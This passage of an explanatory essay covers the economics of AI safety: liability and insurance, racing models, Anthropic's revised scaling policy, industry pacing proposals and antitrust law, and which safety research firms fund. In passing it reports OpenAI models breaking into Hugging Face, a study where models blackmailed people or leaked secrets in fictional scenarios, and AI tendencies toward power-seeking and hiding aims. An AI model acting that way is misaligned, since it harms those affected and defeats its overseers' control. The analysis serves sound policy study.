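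Specialist policies exist. Armilla, a start-up, sells cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI product becomes less accurate than it was when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy rewards reliability, but it would not pay out if a model helped a criminal while remaining as accurate as before.

Frontier developers need far more insurance than this. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured itself for up to $300m against new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300m would cover less than a third of the cost of the accident in the example.

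### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that a company was at fault. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems, victims have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they do not have to prove fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter a great deal in chatbot cases.

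Only individuals can bring claims under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

The new rules are due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) confirmed that date on 4 December, but each country has to write the directive into its own law, and Ireland had not yet published a draft. Hungary was the only member state to have done so by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Developers update their AI models often, so existing models could come under the new rules quite soon.

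The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI. Ramakrishnan describes two relevant California laws, both in force since January 2026. One prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The other lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if they are injured because the operator broke the law's safety rules. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither law makes frontier developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause.

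Campaigners and scholars want to move American law in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, allow class actions, ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for safety certification by private bodies under government supervision. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Third parties would then depend on the certifier's standards to protect them from such misuse, because developers would have much less reason to fear being sued.

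## Competition between developers

The threat of having to pay damages gives a developer a reason to test a model for another month, but during that month it could lose impatient customers to a rival with a similar model. A developer may therefore skip safety work that it would gladly pay for if its competitors paid for it too.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, each decide whether to prepare their next model carefully or quickly. Each firm's profit depends on both decisions. In each cell of the table, Firm A's profit comes first.

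| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A is fast** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 12 by hurrying and 10 by taking care. If B hurries, A earns 6 by hurrying and 4 by taking care. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both hurry and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the factory workers in Mill's example of the nine-hour day faced one too.

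Now suppose that hurrying costs a firm 3 in fines, damages or lost customers:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **A is fast** | 9, 4 | 3, 3 |

If its rival is careful, a firm now earns 10 by taking care and 9 by hurrying. If its rival hurries, it earns 4 by taking care and 3 by hurrying. Both firms therefore take care, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because hurrying previously earned only 2 more than taking care. The penalty has to exceed what a firm gains by hurrying, which may be much less than the harm to the public. But if a firm that hurried alone could earn 30 instead of 12, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

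Developers release new models repeatedly, so they can punish each other for hurrying. If A hurries once and B responds by hurrying in every later round, A gains 2 now and loses 4 in each of those rounds. Hurrying therefore leaves A worse off on average if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. However, the threat only works if B can tell that A hurried, and safety work is hard to see from outside. It also does little to deter a developer that expects its next model to win the race outright.

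### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race of that kind. They assumed that the first team to build a true AI would gain so much power that only its AI mattered. The race runs as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
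3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

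The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

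"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing a safety level from 0 to 1. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a level of *µ*/(*ne*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here *n* is the number of teams, *µ* is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, and *e* is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

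Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
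| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so when *e* is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster.

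Adding competitors can sometimes reduce the risk of disaster. If skill matters enough and each team knows only its own skill level, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. In the model, with the importance of skill (*µ*) set to 4 and the enmity between teams (*e*) set to 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In this model, teams still race even though the winner would lose everything it hoped to gain if a disaster occurred. Making developers suffer from their own accidents may therefore not be enough to stop them racing if they fear losing the race nearly as much. But the model has no customers, courts or regulators, and it assumes that the race ends when one team wins. Real competition has had no such end so far, since several companies have taken turns in the lead.

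### When markets and law are enough

Being first may also be worth less than developers think. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) noted that latecomers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some scholars think latecomers often do better. All three writers worked at OpenAI at the time. They also discussed drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, courts and regulators had made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

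The argument that competing developers have an incentive to make AI safe depends on the usual assumptions that companies and buyers know the dangers, buyers reward safety over the long run, and companies pay for harm to outsiders. It also depends on regulators understanding the technology, companies being unable to escape the rules by moving abroad, and progress being slow enough for customers and courts to react before one company gets far ahead.

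Askell and colleagues thought AI met these conditions less well than most industries. They added that competition would weaken even good incentives, because speed is worth more to a company with a rival close behind.

They then looked for ways to make cooperation more attractive. If *p* is the chance that the other firm will be careful, a firm in the first table expects 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from care and 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from speed. Speed earns 2 more whatever *p* is, so trust alone cannot make care the better choice. If a firm that hurries alone earns 9 instead of 12, care is more profitable when the firm is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If the profit when both hurry also falls from 6 to 5, the firm only needs to be more than half sure.

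Askell and colleagues recommended four ways to change the payoffs or build trust. They wanted people to correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, such as the idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do. They also wanted developers to work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to outside oversight, and face stronger incentives to follow safety standards.

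Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Chemical companies run a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues wrote that the nuclear institute generally has the better reputation, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Voluntary cooperation therefore seems to need outside enforcement.

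Openness can help or hurt, depending on what developers reveal. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to be open about their intentions and conduct so that rivals could trust them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from openness about capability. Current practice is roughly the reverse of what this work supports, because AI companies publish their models' test scores on the day of release, while outsiders struggle to check how carefully the models were developed.

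### A race to the top

Competition can also improve safety. If buyers paid a careful developer 3 more than a hasty one, care would become the best choice in the first table, as it does with the penalty. Tsoy found that firms that buy AI models can similarly take sales from each other by making their products safer.

Anthropic has long hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which developers have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks and noted that laws in California, New York and the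 European Union had drawn on them. Some companies also built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had.

This is real influence, but weaker evidence about profit. Publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a model, and Anthropic did not claim that customers had rewarded any company for having one. Companies may have copied the framework to satisfy governments or their own staff. The filters are more impressive because they cost money to run and sometimes annoy honest users.

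### Who carries the burden of safety

Safety demands can also change which companies can compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan et al., 2024) analyses a market with an established company and a newcomer. In the simplest version, the established company has unlimited data but must meet a safety requirement, while the newcomer faces no such requirement. This might happen if journalists and regulators watched only the largest developers.

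Training a model partly for safety keeps it from reaching the best possible performance, unless the goals of safety and performance coincide perfectly. The established company therefore cannot reach perfect performance even with unlimited data, and the newcomer can match it with a limited amount. Suppose the safety requirement adds 2 percentage points to the established company's error rate, and the newcomer's error rate, in percent, is 100 divided by the square root of its number of training examples. The newcomer then needs 2,500 examples to catch up. If the requirement adds only 1 point, the newcomer needs 10,000.

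A strict safety requirement on the leading developer alone makes it easier for others to enter the market. This is good for competition, but the newcomer wins customers partly by being less safe. When safety and performance are more closely linked, entry becomes harder and the newcomer gains less from carelessness.

Critics of AI companies usually fear that safety rules will keep newcomers out. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Safety rules can favour either large developers or start-ups, depending on whom they cover. If every developer must pay $20m for the same tests, the cost hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. A rule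 that applies only to the largest developers favours start-ups. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which answers part of the accusation.

### Anthropic changes its promise

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the best-known promise in its safety policy, which was to pause training if safety procedures fell behind. An early version, quoted by PC Gamer, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, was more specific. Anthropic would pause training of a new model if it was at least as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, and would wait until that protection was in place. If temporary measures could not make an existing model safe enough, the company would withdraw it from use or delete its weights.

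The promise always had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would also admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with narrower ones:

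| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
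| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a very demanding standard, meaning roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors did. But none of the promises to delay applies in the situation that the race models warn about, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

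Anthropic's main argument was that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited practical problems: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had become less interested in regulation, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

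Williams and Freund wrote that the old policy had another problem: it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worried that the company was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

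Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it added that it might pause in other situations too. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the listed situations applies, though the company does not promise to do so.

The episode supports the theory of the race, because a company founded to put safety first concluded that it could not be careful if its competitors were not. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because it expected a race, not because a rival had forced it to release a dangerous model.

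A conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. Suppose B earns 10 by taking care. Hurrying earns B 12 if B knows that A will be careful no matter what, but only 6 if A will match whatever B does, so a promise to match gives B good reason to be careful. Anthropic's new terms could have this effect if its rivals believed them and could show that they were careful. But the promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless or secretive one would release it.

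### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading companies wanted a joint slowdown. In a June essay about AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, staff from several companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

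Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher and signatory, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Axios also pointed to the enormous sums that companies had already bet on AI. Another common objection is that a pause would help China. If two American firms agreed to be careful while a Chinese firm hurried, they could both end up with the 4 in the first table. Some experts therefore want an international agreement with inspections, like the agreements that limit nuclear weapons.

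On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety research could catch up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, his two reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. As a first step, he proposed giving independent evaluators continuing access to the companies' internal systems, similar to the access employees have. He also wanted companies to coordinate their pace and governments to cooperate across borders.

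To make coordination possible, Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns.

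Zuckerberg had a point. OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for its rivals. Competition evidently does not always prevent a developer from pausing. Those pauses were short, though, and a company that has just had a serious accident has reasons to pause that its competitors lack.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law exists because some prisoner's dilemmas are good for the public. Two shops would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, and customers benefit. Askell and colleagues noted that a price war is a collective action problem for the firms but has mostly good effects on everyone else. The first table would also describe a price war if "careful" were replaced with "high price". Courts therefore have reason to be suspicious when competitors say they would all be better off competing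 less.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how American law would treat a joint pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a promise by competitors not to develop or release products closely resembles one.

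Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of American engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thought a court might be more willing to accept a safety defence for AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and mostly falls on outsiders, but companies can't count on this.

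The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still able to act as a joint restraint |
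| Developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal without any inquiry into the reasons |
| Congress requires all developers to stop at certain danger levels | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to challenge in court. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating are evidence of an agreement. Without them, a developer would have little reason to trust its rivals.

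Cooperation short of a pause is easier to defend, but the law may discourage it too. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter developers from running joint safety tests and sharing information, even when these are clearly beneficial. Holland & Knight found that existing legal protections, including a statute for companies that do research together, only partly cover pacing agreements.

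Competitors who are allowed to discuss safety can agree to do less of it. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, recalled the European case against German carmakers over diesel emissions. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Antitrust law protected the public from pollution in that case.

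On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported. They claim that a joint slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, the plaintiffs treat the executives' replies on 12 September as coordination and allege that it began to take shape with the staff statement in July.

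An antitrust case against the developers may be weak, since several executives can publicly praise an idea without agreeing to carry it out. But a defendant that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage, so if ten million subscribers each lost $10, the companies would owe $300m. A developer that hurries and hurts strangers will often pay much less than the harm it does. The law can therefore punish companies more severely for agreeing to be cautious than for rushing.

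The American government has shown little interest in a broad antitrust exemption for AI companies. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). After AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

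The suspicion is reasonable because developers could profit from a slowdown that did nothing for safety. They could sell their existing models for longer, spend less on new ones and stop cutting prices. Felstead also opposed a general exemption and wanted a narrow one with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. An agreement on release dates would be much easier to use as cover for a cartel than an agreement on minimum tests and security that left each company free to set its own prices and release any model that passed.

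## Which safety work firms fund and which they neglect

A shared set of minimum tests could make every developer do more safety work, but each would still choose what else to work on. Two companies that each spend $10m on safety may use the money differently. One might train its model to stop inventing court cases, an improvement lawyers will pay for. The other might study how a much more capable model could hide its aims, though no customer will pay for that research this year.

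### Who gains from the work

Whether a company funds a piece of safety work depends largely on who benefits from it:

| Who gains most | Example | How the developer gets its money back |
|---|---|---|
| The paying user | Fewer invented facts and deleted files | Higher prices and fewer cancellations |
| The developer | Protection against theft, or against misuse that would cause a scandal | It keeps its lead and its reputation |
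| Third parties | Refusing to help a fraudster or someone building a biological weapon | It avoids fines, damages and bad publicity, if anyone traces the harm |
| Everyone, including rivals | Published methods, or research on systems that nobody has built yet | Mostly by attracting good researchers |

Some safety work protects both a company and people who have no dealings with it. Guarding a model's weights against theft protects the company's lead, but also protects anyone a thief might have used the model to attack. Firms are much more likely to fund work that protects outsiders if it also helps their customers or the firm itself.

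Some safety work makes the product worse for customers. An agent that manages a supply chain has to plan far ahead and pursue its goals persistently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) pointed out that the same tendencies could lead an AI system to seek power, for example by gathering money or control because they help with almost any goal. A company therefore has less reason to fund research that would weaken those tendencies.

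### Research that rivals can use

Published research is especially hard to fund because competitors benefit from it too. Suppose five developers each face the accident curve from the first section and bear a quarter of the harm they cause, but a dollar that any of them spends on research makes all five safer. If total research spending is *R* million dollars, the expected harm from each developer is 100/(1 + *R*) million dollars.

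As before, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm wants spending to reach the point where (1 + *R*)² = 25, so *R* = 4. Once one developer has spent $4m, the others would lose money by adding to it. For society, another dollar reduces the harm from all five developers, so the best total is where (1 + *R*)² = 500, or about $21m. If there were only one developer, the best total would be $9m, but actual spending would still be $4m.

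A developer can recover more of its costs by keeping the results of its safety research secret and selling a safer product than its rivals, but the rivals must then repeat the research or go without it. Delaney and colleagues noted that secrecy is especially tempting when the research also makes a system more capable. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found some evidence that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

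Companies still publish a lot of safety research. Publishing helps them hire scientists who want their work read, and a developer also gains if its methods prevent an accident at a rival that would have damaged the whole industry's reputation. But these benefits depend on how interesting or visible the research is, not on how much harm it prevents.

### Rewarding what people can measure

Companies also neglect work whose results are hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when, according to economic theory, they should pay employees for their output. Economists usually answered that tying pay to output makes employees bear the risk of bad luck. Holmström and Milgrom added that most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than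 others.

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to spend less time teaching curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. The more an employer rewards the measured task, the more pay employees give up for each hour they spend on the other one. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the unmeasured task is essential, and employees would do some of it without a bonus, it can be best to pay no bonus for the measured task.

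An engineer at an AI company might have 40 hours to divide between raising a model's score on a safety test and looking for faults that no test covers. Suppose that progress on each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and that the engineer initially values progress on both equally. A bonus then makes progress on the test worth two or three times as much to the engineer. If the model is only safe when both tasks go well, so that its safety depends on progress on one multiplied by progress on the other, the bonus makes the model less safe:

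| Value of progress on the test, relative to other faults | Hours on the test | Hours on other faults | Safety, compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Twice as much | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Three times as much | 36 | 4 | 60% |

Total hours are fixed here, which makes the bonus look worse than it may be in practice. If the engineer would otherwise do no safety work, a bonus for the test is much better than no bonus.

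Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide work into jobs. An employer can give tasks that are easy to measure to some employees, with strong rewards, and give the rest to others on fixed pay. An AI company could similarly pay a separate team to look for unknown faults, though it would still compete with other teams for computing power.

The company is in the same position as the engineer. Customers and journalists can see a test score much more easily than a search for unknown faults, so the company has reason to spend its money on raising the score.

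### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure only what companies would improve anyway by making their models more capable.

The researchers tested 26 chat models on general abilities, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other.

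| Safety benchmark | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give good answers in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
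| Human Jailbreaks | Resist tricks that people use to get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on one of these benchmarks and call it progress on safety, a practice they named "safetywashing". They criticised Google DeepMind for using part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, because scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability and the benchmark's creators had intended that part only as a comparison.

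Most benchmarks that track capability reward things customers want, such as correct answers. Flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse as models improved, so they need separate work. The high correlation with capability suggests that truthfulness, though important, will probably improve without special funding, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. A benchmark with a low correlation can still be a poor one. The models tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far weaker than the best ones today.

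Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested newer models on benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' average accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the number of harmless records they correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.16. Whether the benchmark seems to measure capability therefore depends on how researchers score the answers.

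A worse problem with R-Judge's official score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results. The program catches every unsafe record, and because about 53% of the records are unsafe, it is right slightly more than half the time.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It treats a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, but it judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge safe, the lowest share of any model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may be less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

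Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory. They found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. Even so, a buyer who wants a safe agent could choose a different one depending on which benchmark the seller advertises.

### What companies publish

Published papers give a rough idea of which safety work firms fund. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

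| Research area | Papers | What the company gains, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | A much more helpful product |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps ideas for better models |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Access to higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for customers and regulators |
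| Power-seeking | 3 | Little at the time, and perhaps a less useful agent |
| Models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | Little, and perhaps public alarm or legal trouble |
| Dangerous interactions between AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but little credit for preventing failures that are hard to blame on one company |

The other seven papers covered honesty, removing dangerous knowledge and alternative designs for AI. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

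The pattern mostly fits the commercial explanation, but interpretability is an exception. Customers hardly notice it, yet it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than profit does.

They expected companies to keep neglecting research on models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and fundamentally safer designs. They thought Anthropic might continue studying models built to misbehave, even against its commercial interest. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a related study that placed AI models in fictional situations where they could blackmail people or leak secrets. Anthropic's own models were among those that misbehaved, so the results were poor advertising for the company.

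Strauss and colleagues made a much broader count, collecting 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 about safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint papers according to the number of authors from each institution.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The last two figures are low partly because they are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just those about safety.

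Companies wrote relatively more than universities about faults that annoy their customers and less about harm to other people. About 16 of every thousand company papers covered false answers and coding errors, compared with 8 of every thousand university papers. For misinformation, the figures were about 5 for companies and 15 for universities. The numbers are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation, and they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots.

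Counts like these miss a lot:

- They treat a short paper and the work of fifty people for a year as equal.
- They leave out most of the work of running safeguards, guarding computers and watching for misuse.
- They depend on search rules. Delaney and colleagues' zero for interactions between AI systems leaves out relevant work at Google DeepMind, while Strauss and colleagues' data lacks the citations for Ouyang and colleagues' famous paper on human feedback.
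- They omit research that companies keep secret, whether to hide it from rivals, avoid helping attackers or protect themselves from lawsuits.

Secrecy makes some gaps look larger than they are. A company has good reasons not to publish its best defences against people who try to trick its models, so a shortage of papers on that subject is weak evidence of low spending. Companies have less reason to hide research with no commercial or military use, so if they publish nothing about a fundamentally safer way to build AI, they are probably not doing much work on it.

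### Whether outside money replaces the companies' own

Charities and governments can pay for research that companies neglect, but if they fund research the companies would otherwise pay for, they may just save the companies money. In the example of the five developers, suppose a charity pays for $3m of the same research. The developers want $4m in total, so they cut their own spending to $1m and nobody is any safer. If the charity pays for $10m, the developers spend nothing, so the total rises by only $6m.

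Some people concerned with charitable funding for AI safety go further and argue that visible failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, make companies, governments and the public take the danger more seriously. If a charity helps prevent small failures, it may also prevent the alarm that would have led to more safety work. They would rather fund ambitious research that companies won't attempt, ways to verify an international treaty, or political campaigns.

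Relying on this is dangerous, because a failure can hurt people and a frightened government may still do nothing useful. Supporters of the argument accept that preventing failures becomes essential once AI systems are capable enough to take over, but they don't know when systems will reach that point.

The simpler claim about spending is stronger, but it assumes that the charity's work can replace the company's. Some work loses its value when the company does it. Delaney and colleagues warned that a company may design safety tests that its own models easily pass, and that outside testers may be lenient if the company pays them. A test by someone with no stake in the result is worth funding even if the company already runs its own.

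Outside research can also make the company's own safety work more effective. Suppose that a published method makes each dollar of safety spending do as much as four dollars did before. On the curve from the first section, it would have these effects:

| Share of harm borne | Safety spending before | Safety spending after | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
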